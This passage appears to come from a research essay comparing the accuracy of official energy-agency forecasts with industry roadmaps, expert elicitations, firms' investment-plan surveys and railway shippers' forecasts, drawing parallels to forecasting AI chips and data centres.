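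The IEA's forecast of flat growth may be right this time. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* describes a fall in renewable additions this year, with a surge expected afterwards. Evans acknowledged in 2016 that the IEA's forecast might one day prove right, since growth in a new technology can shift from exponential to linear as it spreads. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer disagree, and expect the solar market to reach 1,000 GW a year before 2030.

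The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to correct an official forecast for its past bias. For twenty years, a planner would have done well to assume that the IEA's solar forecasts were too low. Doubling the current forecast because of that record would mean expecting 1,200 GW a year, and if growth is levelling off, the correction would do more harm than the original bias.

### Did industry forecast better?

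A low official forecast does not mean that the industry's forecast was right. The usual evidence for the industry's accuracy is a 2015 comparison of old wind and solar capacity projections with the outcomes, by the consultancy Meister Consultants Group. CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* reports that the comparison used five forecasts for global wind power and four for solar. The wind forecasts were two from the IEA, two from the environmental campaign group Greenpeace, and one from the Global Wind Energy Council, the wind industry's trade body. The solar forecasts were two from the IEA and two from Greenpeace.

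Greenpeace's 2010 scenarios came closest for both wind and solar. The wind scenario followed the actual curve almost exactly. The solar scenario was the best of the four, but actual capacity was nearly double the forecast. Creutzig also found that Greenpeace's solar scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were all too low.

Meister's comparison contains only one forecast from an industry body, for one technology, and it did not rank first. Greenpeace published the 2015 edition of its scenario jointly with the wind council and a solar trade association, so producers' knowledge may well have helped. But Greenpeace is a campaign group, not a producer, and its scenarios assumed drastic changes in policy and business that it was campaigning for. Vorrath notes in *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all* that only the most aggressive projections were close. The highest forecasts tend to look best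 when a technology booms, and Meister compared forecasts for only two technologies, both of which boomed.

Market analysts, who work closely with the industry, also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) gives two examples from 2019. The research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of new solar in 2021, and by early 2021 it had raised that to 160 to 209 GW. It acknowledged that its past forecasts had almost always been near the outcome or well below it. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected annual additions to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but additions in 2024 reached 593 GW, almost five times as much.

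Research firms such as BloombergNEF, IHS Markit and Wood Mackenzie had more recent price and order data than the IEA. Their forecasts in 2021 were also higher. The IEA expected 145 GW of new solar capacity that year, BloombergNEF at least 160 GW and IHS Markit 181 GW. But the firms still wrongly assumed that growth would soon stop. Like the agencies, they also had trouble predicting policy. Wood Mackenzie raised its US solar forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17% after the US government extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020.

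Yuen and Roach write that the oil company BP's forecasts of renewable energy have generally been more accurate than those of the EIA and IEA, though they give no error figures. Because BP mostly sells a competing product, this would be evidence for the accuracy of a well-resourced private forecaster more than of solar producers. None of these comparisons evaluates a forecast by a company that makes solar panels, so the agencies' errors on solar do not establish that producers forecast it accurately.

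### Hydrogen, nuclear power and carbon capture

The record of producers' plans is much clearer for green hydrogen, which companies make by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolysers. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects that developers had announced for completion in 2023. They compared three yearly editions of the IEA's project database and independently researched what had been built.

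In 2021, developers were promising 4.3 GW of new electrolysers for 2023. The figure fell to 2.6 GW in 2022 and to 1.0 GW during 2023. Only 0.3 GW was running on schedule, a realisation ratio of 7% relative to the 2021 figure. The ratio for 2022 was 6%.

Even the 7% figure overstates how well the early announcements did. Virtually none of the capacity on the 2021 list opened on time, as 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the database. Nearly all of the 0.3 GW must therefore have come from projects that joined the 2023 schedule later. A planner in 2021 who discounted the total by 93% would have forecast the right capacity, but only because of projects that weren't yet on the list.

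Even hydrogen projects with firm commitments rarely opened on time. Of the projects on the 2022 list that had a final investment decision or were already under construction, only 8% had met their date a year later. Projects still at the concept or feasibility stage almost never opened on time. Paper companies' announcements were much more likely to survive if they included a date, but having a date made little difference for the hydrogen projects in this sample, all of which had one.

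Odenweller and Ueckerdt point to rising costs, too few buyers willing to sign contracts, and governments that were slow to deliver promised support. The pandemic and the European energy crisis may have made these two years unusually bad. "On schedule" is also a strict standard, since many of the late projects may yet open. Developers still raised the capacity announced for 2030 from 161 GW to 422 GW between 2021 and 2023, and 97% of it had no final investment decision.

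Carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories and buries it underground, has had similarly high failure rates, according to research that Odenweller and Ueckerdt cite. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia first expected its two new reactors to enter service in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors did so in 2023 and 2024. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them partly built in 2017. These two well-known cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show how far forecasts can miss.

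The EIA's projections of US nuclear generation, by contrast, were fairly accurate. Nuclear generation was easier to forecast because almost all of it came from reactors that had been running for decades, and the main uncertainty was when owners would retire them. The agency's accuracy about old reactors is therefore not a fair standard for judging developers' forecasts about new ones.

### Small units and large projects

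One explanation for the contrast is that solar panels are small and mass-produced, while nuclear reactors and carbon-capture plants are large projects adapted to their sites. Panel costs fall as factories gain practice, and a faulty panel is cheap to replace. An installer can cover a roof in days. Thousands of households and firms decide separately to buy, and most of them never announce a plan that a forecaster could count. The developer of a reactor or carbon-capture plant has to arrange permits, finance and customers years in advance, and usually announces the project to attract them. Outsiders will therefore tend to underestimate growth in small units, and developers will tend to promise more large projects than they build.

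The solar forecasts came from agencies and the hydrogen forecasts from developers, so either the technology or the forecaster could explain the difference in their errors. Al Irsyad and colleagues provide a better test, with one forecaster and different technologies. In its outlooks from 2006 to 2010, the EIA expected strong growth in geothermal power, which requires exploration and drilling at each site, and later cut those projections. Over much the same period it kept raising its solar projections, which were still too low. The errors were opposite even though the agency applied the same rule about existing law to both technologies. The EU governments' plans show the same contrast.

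Shale also fits the explanation if a well counts as a small unit that drillers repeat thousands of times. Wind fits less well. Turbines are factory products everywhere, but the United States built far more than the EIA projected, while several European countries fell well short of their own plans, partly because of delays, including those caused by local residents' objections. Offshore wind is harder to install, and the IEA cut its forecast of new offshore capacity by 27% in 2025 after developers cancelled projects and several auctions drew too few bids.

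Hydrogen is a difficult case because its central component is modular, and small, mass-produced technologies can grow fast. Factories can mass-produce the electrolyser stack, the part that splits the water, but Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that engineers still have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site. Fast growth also requires demand at the price offered, and most hydrogen developers had no committed buyer, whereas Germany and other countries had guaranteed solar owners a price for their electricity.

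An AI data centre combines both kinds of technology. Its chips are mass-produced and improve with each generation, much like solar panels, while a gigawatt campus needs its own site, permits and grid connection. If AI forecasts follow the pattern of energy forecasts, agencies are more likely to underestimate the number of chips, and developers to overestimate how many campuses will open on time. The comparison with hydrogen is limited because the largest AI companies already have customers and can pay for much of their construction from revenue. Their plans should therefore come true more often than 7% of the time, but the hydrogen record can't be used to estimate how much more often.

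## Cost forecasts, industry roadmaps and large samples of technology forecasts

The agencies' solar projections were too low partly because they assumed that panels would cost more than they did. A producer's inside knowledge should be most useful for forecasting the cost and design of its next product. Researchers have tested this by comparing expert forecasts with those from very simple formulas, and the solar industry's published roadmap with what its factories later made.

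### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasts

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Forecasters also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost in t years = cost now × (1 − a)^t

Here a is the yearly fall, which the forecaster estimates from past data. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It makes cost depend on experience, measured by the total number of units ever produced:

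future cost = cost now × (future cumulative production ÷ cumulative production now)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls 20% with each doubling. Koomey accused the IEA of ignoring this kind of steady fall in its solar projections.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 10.6% a year, and a forecaster using Moore's law would find the same 10.6% in the data. If growth then slows so that each doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

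Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both formulas on 51 products and technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a past date for years whose outcomes are already known. They generally estimated each trend from only five yearly changes. The formulas performed about equally well because the cumulative production of most products had grown smoothly and exponentially.

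Wright's law did no better, even though Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the true production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Anyone who had put the IEA's solar projections into Wright's law would have forecast panel prices that were too high. Wright's law also doesn't prove that production lowers costs, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

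Lafond and colleagues also give a formula for how fast the errors should grow. In the simplest version of Moore's law, with costs in logarithms, it is

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the size of the typical random change in cost from one year to the next, h is the horizon in years, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. If K is 10% and the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error is about 11% one year ahead and a factor of 1.7 ten years ahead. With twenty past changes, the ten-year error falls to a factor of about 1.5. A forecaster who extrapolates AI-chip trends from a few years of data should therefore expect large errors by the mid-2030s, even if the underlying trend never changes.

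Forecasters using Wright's law must also choose whose production to count. A factory's costs may fall with every unit made worldwide, or mostly with units of its own design or from its own country. *The structure of technological learning* examines this choice for electrolysers and finds that several defensible versions of the law give materially different cost projections from the same learning rate.

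### Experts against the formulas

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. They typically request three figures: a cost that the actual cost has only a 10% chance of falling below, one that it has only a 10% chance of exceeding, and a middle value. Experts can use information that has not yet reached any dataset, such as a promising result in their own laboratory, whereas the formulas use only past costs and, for Wright's law, production.

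In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts they generated from various earlier years, using four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists the six technologies as nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two types of electrolyser.

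The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, one of the research institutes involved. The models' ranges did better partly because they were wider. But the experts chose their own narrow ranges, and a planner who trusted those ranges would have been surprised too often.

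Both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces, that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured. If so, the six results largely reflect one shared cause and are not six independent tests. The results also cover at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

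In 2015, 163 wind specialists forecast the cost of electricity from new wind farms. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, much more than the median expert had expected even in a low-cost scenario. Extrapolating the long-term learning rate would have been about as inaccurate as the expert forecasts, because costs fell two to four times as fast with each doubling of cumulative capacity as they had before.

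Experts may hesitate to forecast steep cost falls because such forecasts sound foolish. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although solar power costs had fallen that fast. This caution seems to have lasted, since *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent research in which many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

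Researchers can also ask experts about a technology's design, which they judge more reliably than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology's components are and how much engineers must customise them for each site. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check against past data for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. For AI hardware, an engineer would rate how standardised the next server rack will be, and a model would use that rating to project the rack's price in 2030.

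### Does it matter where an expert works?

Meng and colleagues tested people against formulas, so their result does not show whether industry experts forecast better than academics or officials. Other research has compared experts by employer, but mostly on what they expect and how sure they are.

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini) combined 16 surveys in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, biofuels and electricity from biomass. It measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the high and low estimates, divided by the middle one. After adjusting for differences between the surveys, academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts (for example, about 56% of the middle estimate instead of 50%). Public-sector experts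 also tended to give wider ranges than private-sector experts, but that result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

The way researchers ran the survey affected the width of experts' ranges more than where the experts worked. Experts gave ranges 33% wider in face-to-face interviews than online or by post, perhaps because an interviewer can press them to imagine extreme outcomes. The effect of working in academia came mainly from estimates for nuclear power, so it may not apply to other technologies. Greater confidence does not indicate greater accuracy, and the actual costs for 2030 are still unknown. Since experts' ranges have tended to be too narrow, the extra confidence of industry experts is probably unwarranted.

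Industry experts sometimes forecast higher costs than other experts did. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *Descriptive statistics*, found that industry experts expected nuclear power in 2030 to cost 32% more than academics did, while public-sector experts expected it to cost 14% more than academics did. For solar power, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* found no effect of employer on the central estimates of 65 experts. An engineer answering a researcher's questions has no project to sell and may remember earlier overruns. The optimism in company plans, such as the schedules of the Vogtle nuclear plant's owners, may therefore come more from the purpose of the announcement than from what the firm's engineers believe.

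Five years after the wind survey, the accuracy of experts' forecasts had no detectable relationship with the type of organisation they worked for. The more accurate experts had expected lower costs and allowed for a wider range of outcomes. These results don't support the idea that people who work in the industry are better at forecasting its costs, though five years is a short test of forecasts that ran for decades.

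### The solar industry's roadmap

A technology roadmap sets out how an industry expects its products and manufacturing methods to change. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, published by the German engineering association VDMA, has appeared nearly every year since 2010. It is one of the few long series of forecasts that come directly from an industry. Companies and research institutes fill in questionnaires about the coming decade, and the roadmap reports the median answers. The 2020 edition had 55 contributors.

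Baliozian, Tepner and colleagues (2020), in *The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics*, measured the accuracy of eight of the roadmap's regular projections. For each projection, they averaged the absolute percentage error across editions at every horizon, then fitted a straight line to show how much the error grew with each extra year.

| Projection | Growth in error per year of horizon |
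|---|---|
| Width of the printed metal lines on a cell | 1.5% |
| Electrical resistance of the cell's surface layer | 1.9% |
| Speed of printing machines | 2.9% |
| Mass of multicrystalline silicon ingots | 3.1% |
| Thickness of multicrystalline wafers | 4.9% |
| Electrical losses inside the silicon | 5.7% |
| Silver used per cell | 5.8% |
| Market share of half-size cells | 8.1% |

Over five years, the error grows by about 8 percentage points for the width of the metal lines and by about 40 for the market share of half-size cells. The smallest errors are impressive for an industry changing so fast. But the authors took the "actual" values from later editions of the same roadmap, so the test would miss any mistake the roadmap's contributors kept making. Three of the authors worked for VDMA or Hanwha Q Cells, a manufacturer whose research chief chairs the roadmap's steering committee.

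The choice of projections matters even more. Three of the eight concern multicrystalline silicon, a cheaper material made of many small crystals. The roadmap's forecast of the mass of multicrystalline ingots was fairly accurate, but its forecast of how many manufacturers would keep using them was badly wrong.

Vicari Stefani, Kim and colleagues found this mistake in *Historical market projections and the future of silicon solar cells* by checking market shares in the roadmap's editions from 2012 to 2023. Multicrystalline wafers had over 60% of the market in 2012, and the roadmap's short-term forecasts for them were good until 2018. Then manufacturers switched rapidly to monocrystalline silicon, which consists of a single crystal and makes more efficient cells. The table lists this and other misses that pv magazine reported in March 2024.

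| Technology | Roadmap's forecast of market share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multicrystalline wafers | About 45% in 2022 (2018 edition) | Under 3% |
| PERC, a more efficient cell with a treated rear surface | About 40% in 2020 (editions from around 2013) | Over 80% |
| Heterojunction, a cell with thin layers of a different form of silicon | 15% in 2023 (2015 edition) | Under 5% |
| Tandem cells, which stack two materials | Up to 6% by about 2024 | Almost none |

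The multicrystalline forecast was 15 times too high at a horizon of four years. The roadmap also expected PERC too late and heterojunction and tandem cells too early, so industry optimism alone does not explain its errors. Vicari Stefani and colleagues explain this difference by noting that a factory could move to PERC by adding two main steps to its existing process, while heterojunction needed largely new equipment. In 2022 a heterojunction line cost 360 million yuan per gigawatt of yearly output, compared with 150 million for PERC. The contributors seem to have given too much weight to a technology's potential and too little to how easily factories could adopt it.

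The roadmap's short-term forecasts for PERC and the older design that PERC replaced were reasonably accurate. Its forecasts for TOPCon, a newer cell that factories can make with much of their PERC equipment, closely matched market shares up to the time of the audit. Markus Fischer, who chairs the steering committee, told pv magazine that the roadmap is much more accurate two years ahead than ten. He added that the move from PERC to TOPCon was by then going faster than the 2022 and 2023 editions had predicted.

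A rival roadmap from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association forecast PERC more accurately. Its first edition, in 2016, projected that PERC and its variants would pass 75% of the market by 2022 and that the older design would fall to about 10%. The international roadmap published in 2017 projected only about 65% for PERC in 2027. Contributors to the international roadmap came mostly from Europe, according to Baliozian and colleagues, while Chinese firms ran most of the world's cell factories. The Chinese association was therefore closer to the companies that would decide whether to adopt PERC. This would fit the earlier argument that producers forecast their own actions better than other people's, though it is only one success. The Chinese roadmap's 2019 edition was too optimistic about heterojunction, much as the international one was.

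### How a roadmap can make itself come true

A roadmap is partly a plan, and it may be accurate because the companies that read it act on it. Baliozian and colleagues say that a roadmap identifies trends and also sets development targets and the requirements for meeting them.

The semiconductor industry's roadmap is the best-known example of a forecast that helps bring about what it predicts. The industry's trade associations published it from the 1990s until 2016. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals, test equipment and design software, which come from different firms. Each supplier has to start work years ahead, and none can earn much from being ready before the others. A shared date solves this problem because each supplier works towards it expecting the others to do the same, and chipmakers plan their factories on that assumption. If enough firms believe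 the date, the new generation arrives roughly on time.

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, similarly attributes the cost declines of Moore's law to the industry's own effort, which the expectation of progress helps to sustain. It points out that this doesn't explain how such a process begins, or whether it applies to solar panels and batteries. Coordination also can't overcome physical limits. Chipmakers expected to keep raising processor clock speeds after the early 2000s, but the chips became too hot.

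A shared roadmap's accuracy therefore does not show how much its contributors foresaw. An outside agency that copied the published dates would have scored just as well. To separate foresight from coordination, a researcher would need private forecasts from the firms, or a similar industry with no roadmap to compare.

Coordination may also explain part of the pattern in the solar audits. Every manufacturer gains from thinner metal lines, so machine makers and cell makers can work towards the same figure. They cannot coordinate on a published market share for a cell design in the same way, because each firm wants to back the winning design before its rivals do, and a firm that sees rivals switching has a reason to switch faster. Forecasts of AI hardware cover both kinds of question, since chipmakers and their suppliers can agree on when a new manufacturing process should be ready, but each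 has its own interest in whether customers buy Nvidia's chips or Google's.

### Large samples of technology forecasts

Solar cells and wind farms are only a few cases. Two linked projects collected hundreds of forecasts on many subjects and looked for features that the accurate ones shared.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. The project began with about 300 technology forecasts that analysts examined for the US Department of Defense. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, though often not on the predicted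 date. Quantitative methods were better at predicting the timing. Timing matters for data centres because a planner may be fairly sure that a campus will open but still need to know the year.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources, although scoring them took more interpretation. This is their closest comparison of official and industry forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate. The other sources were not all producers, and a sample of a few hundred forecasts on many subjects could easily miss a moderate difference. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, for reasons that could not be determined from the data.

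*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), produced for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, extended the work to horizons of ten years or more. Analysts extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, established the outcome of 435, and kept 423 for the statistical tests. They counted a forecast of a date as a success if the error was no more than 30% of the horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

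| Method | Forecasts tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess, for comparison | | 21% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the results do not support this for experts. The test measured only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. The experts, at 17% against 21% for guessing, were not significantly worse, but that does not show they were better.

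The ranking of methods is also hard to separate from the choice of documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by RAND, a research institute, and some of its predictions were so vague that the analysts struggled to score them. About half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. So the gap between 49% and 17% may be due more to the subjects than to the methods.

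Mullins found that the forecast horizon had almost no effect on success rates, which were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20 years. The apparent conflict with Fye and colleagues may arise because the scoring rule allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three. Forecasts may also lose most of their accuracy within the first decade, which Mullins's sample excludes.

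The sample's "industry organizations" category could mislead anyone comparing industry with government, because none of its five documents came from a producer forecasting its own technology. They came from RAND, the research institute Battelle, an energy study group called the Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, and the Club of Rome, which sponsored the environmental study *Limits to Growth* and one of the other reports. Adding up the results by document gives a success rate of 36% for government and 30% for these organisations. Excluding the 1964 RAND study raises the second figure to 57%, based on only 28 forecasts, so which group looks more accurate depends on that one document.

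## How well firms' surveyed investment plans predict what they do

Neither of those large samples includes many producers' forecasts of their own actions, but investment surveys have collected thousands. A statistical office or publisher asks firms how much they will spend on buildings and equipment, and publishes only the totals. A firm has little reason to exaggerate, because no investor or rival will see its answer. The surveys therefore come close to testing what firms know about their future spending when they have no project to promote.

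### What the surveys ask

*Plant and Equipment Programs and their Realization* (Friend and Bronfenbrenner, 1955) describes a survey of business investment that the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began after the Second World War. Each quarter, about 1,000 corporations registered with the SEC and over 1,100 other manufacturers reported what they had just spent and what they planned to spend in the current quarter and the next. Early each year they also gave a figure for the whole year. Statisticians used the replies to estimate total investment by all non-farm businesses.

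A firm that answers a survey in February has often already ordered machines or arranged loans, and changing a budget takes time and effort. Its answer should therefore help predict its investment over the coming year. But firms tend to leave out small purchases and projects they are unsure about, which makes their reported plans too low.

*Capital Expenditures Forecasts by Individual Firms* (Levine 1960) attributes part of this problem to the wording of the question. A firm with $8 million of approved projects and another $2 million that it will probably approve later could reasonably answer either $8 million or $10 million. The Commerce-SEC form asked for "anticipated" spending but defined it by present planning. The publisher McGraw-Hill, which ran a rival survey, asked what firms "now plan to invest".

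### Accurate totals from inaccurate firms

Lamont (1999) found in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* that plans firms reported at the start of the year explained more than three-quarters of the variation in real growth of total US investment between 1948 and 1993. This measures how closely changes in spending followed changes in plans. It would not reveal a steady bias, since plans could explain 100% of the variation even if firms always spent 10% more than they planned.

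The bias in the early Commerce-SEC totals was small. Actual spending was within 5% of plans in six of the eight years from 1947 to 1954. It exceeded plans by 16% in 1947, the survey's first full year, and by 15% in 1950, when the Korean War broke out after firms had replied. The plans also correctly showed a fall in spending in 1949, which an extrapolation of the previous trend would have missed. Friend and Bronfenbrenner found the plans only slightly more accurate than projections from actual first-quarter spending, but the plans were available a quarter earlier.

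The individual firms' answers behind these totals were poor forecasts. Levine reports that close to half the firms in the Commerce-SEC survey and a similar Canadian one missed their own predictions by 40% or more. In the detailed breakdown, which covers manufacturers, the share was 48% in the United States in 1949 and over 60% in Canada in 1949 and 1950. A quarter of the Canadian manufacturers spent at least three times what they had forecast for 1950, but Canada's total investment that year, including public investment, was only 5% above the forecast.

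Surveyed plans can predict total investment much better than they predict each firm's investment, because some firms spend more than planned and others less, and these errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 firms each plan to spend $10 million, and each typically misses by $4 million, or 40%, for unrelated reasons. The typical error in the total is $4 million multiplied by the square root of 100, or $40 million, which is only 4% of the planned $1 billion.

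If a recession also makes every firm cut its spending by 15% of its plan, the total falls short by a further $150 million. Surveying 10,000 such firms would shrink the first error from 4% to 0.4%, but the recession would still leave the total 15% below plan.

Firms' errors also cancel well only when many firms of similar size make up the total. With only four equal firms, their separate misses would typically leave a 20% error in the total. This is a concern for AI, where a few hyperscalers do most of the spending. But the largest firms in the Commerce-SEC survey forecast their spending much more accurately than the smallest. Firms planning large investments relative to their existing assets were also more accurate than those planning small ones. Both findings suggest that a hyperscaler's plan for the coming year should be much more accurate than the average firm's.

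The government also asked firms whose 1949 spending differed greatly from their plans to explain why. Changes in the outlook for sales and earnings accounted for nearly half the cases of underspending. Firms that overspent were more likely to mention equipment supply, costs, competition, new products, or items they had left out of the plan. A fall in sales can hit many firms at once, so it is more likely than an omitted item to distort the total.

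### Next year and four years ahead

McGraw-Hill asked firms about later years as well as the coming one, so its surveys show how the accuracy of plans changes with how far ahead they are made. *Short-Run Capital Expenditure Anticipations and Realizations* (Eisner 1978) compared plans for the coming year with actual spending from 1955 to 1968. *Longer Term Capital Expenditure Anticipations* (Eisner 1978) did the same for plans made three to four years ahead. The table shows the share of the variation in spending over time that plans explained. The samples and scaling differ slightly between the two columns.

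| | Plans for the coming year | Plans made three to four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual firms | 67% | 4% |
| Industry averages | 90% | 40% |

A firm's plan was a far better guide to its investment in the coming year than its past spending, which explained only 15% of the variation in a similar test. One-year plans explained 91% of the variation for utilities but only 45% for stores. Eisner thought utilities probably planned more carefully and made firmer commitments. A data centre is more like a power plant than a shop refit in that its owner has to commit to land, power and equipment well in advance.

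On average, firms spent 3% to 5% less than their one-year plans, after adjusting for inflation. They met or exceeded their plans in boom years such as 1955 and 1965, and fell well short in the recessions of 1958 and 1960. So a correction estimated from boom years would have made forecasts worse in a recession.

Eisner called the longer-range plans of individual firms "almost worthless" as forecasts. The plans were also about a third too low, because firms had not yet thought of, or did not report, many projects they later carried out. But over a shorter horizon, developers of green hydrogen plants promised many times what they built. Firms answering a confidential survey mostly report projects they expect to carry out, while firms making a public announcement may be trying to attract money and customers. The direction of the error therefore depends on why a firm gave the figure, so a discount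 estimated from public announcements should not be applied to survey answers.

Firms that plan their investment accurately a year ahead may still misjudge their markets. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2015) used a quarterly Duke University survey that asks finance chiefs how much their company's earnings and capital spending will change over the next 12 months. The finance chiefs' earnings expectations helped explain both planned and actual investment, even after allowing for standard measures such as the company's stock-market value relative to its assets. But past profits predicted the errors in those expectations, apparently because the finance chiefs expected recent trends to continue.

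A firm that is wrong about its future profits may still invest as planned, because it acts on what it believes. Surveyed plans could therefore forecast next year's AI spending accurately even if AI companies are overestimating their future revenue. In later years, disappointing revenue would give them reason to cut back. Many companies could overestimate revenue at the same time, because their expectations follow the same recent trends.

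### When firms forecast their customers' orders

A much longer test of business forecasts comes from American railways, which from 1927 published quarterly forecasts of how many freight cars shippers would need, compiled from company traffic managers' estimates. Shipments depend on customers' orders, so these managers were forecasting something their firms only partly controlled.

Hultgren (1955), in *Forecasts of Railway Traffic*, compared 99 of the national forecasts with a simple rule that applied the average seasonal change from the previous five years to the latest quarter's traffic. The rule missed by 6.47% on average, ignoring signs, while the shippers missed by 7.51%. The shippers were wrong in 20 quarters about whether traffic would rise or fall from a year earlier, whereas repeating the last direction would have been wrong in 14.

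Time magazine reported in 1942 that the average of the shippers' forecasts had been accurate to within 2% over 19 years, apparently counting from 1923, when shippers formed their first regional boards. Errors in opposite directions probably canceled out in that average.

The largest errors came in the Great Depression. For the second quarter of 1932, shippers forecast needing 5.1 million cars but used 3.6 million. In *How Could Everyone Have Been So Wrong?*, Klug, Landon-Lane and White (2002) tested two statistical methods on the period from 1927 to 1940, using only data available at the time. One, Holt-Winters, continually updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern. Both methods cut the typical error by about a third, because each bad quarter automatically lowered the next forecast.

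The shippers kept expecting a recovery like those that had ended the recessions of the 1920s. Hundreds of firms shared this belief, so combining their forecasts did not remove the error. The forecasts were most biased for industrial and construction goods, such as coal, steel and cement. Forecasts of farm shipments also had large errors in some quarters but were less biased, since harvests could turn out either better or worse than expected.

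Insiders did better in a smaller, later test. Ferber (1960), in *The Railroad Shippers' Forecasts and the Illinois Employers' Labor Force Anticipations*, examined seven industries in the Midwest from July 1952 to December 1955, leaving out errors clearly caused by strikes. The table gives the average absolute error.

| Industry | Shippers | Simple extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Food, except meat | 4.9% | 7.4% |
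| Meat packing | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| Iron and steel | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Fabricated metals | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Non-electrical machinery | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Transportation equipment | 4.0% | 27.0% |
| Automobiles and parts | 16.6% | 19.6% |

The shippers' forecasts were more accurate than extrapolation in five of the seven industries, though each result is based on only 11 to 14 quarters. Ferber's extrapolation rule was also probably easier to beat than Hultgren's, because it used the seasonal change from a single earlier year instead of an average over five.

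Some of the shippers' errors may have come from the form, which asked them to compare the next quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Ferber suggests that traffic managers looked at the change over the past year, assumed the next change would be smaller, and so forecast a partial return to the old level. The state asked employers in the same region for their current and expected workforce, and they did not make this mistake. Their four-month forecasts were more accurate than the shippers' in six of the seven industries. Ferber found that most of this gap arose because employment fluctuates less than freight, so it is weak evidence that firms forecast their own hiring better than their customers' orders.

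Accuracy may also depend on who answers the survey. Modigliani and Sauerlender (1955), in *Economic Expectations and Plans of Firms in Relation to Short-term Forecasting*, found that top executives surveyed by *Fortune* magazine beat a simple extrapolation of sales in four of five types of business. The shippers did worse than extrapolation, as did the mostly small and medium-sized firms surveyed by the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet.

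The railways also provide a rare comparison of industry and official forecasts. When they asked regulators for higher prices, they had a reason to forecast low traffic, since busy railways need smaller price rises. Government departments that opposed the increases had a reason to forecast high traffic. In a July 1951 case, according to Hultgren, the railways forecast 632 billion ton-miles of freight for the year, and the departments' forecasts ranged from 646 billion to 790 billion. Actual traffic was 647 billion. The railways' forecast was 2.3% too low, and most of the official ones were too high by a larger margin. But half the year had already passed, and the departments were arguing a case, so this is weak evidence of how a neutral agency would have done.

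In December 1948, by contrast, the railways overestimated 1949 traffic by about 17%, even though a high forecast was against their interest. They had not foreseen a recession, and the resulting error was much larger than any advantage they might have gained by skewing the forecast.

### Correcting plans with realisation ratios

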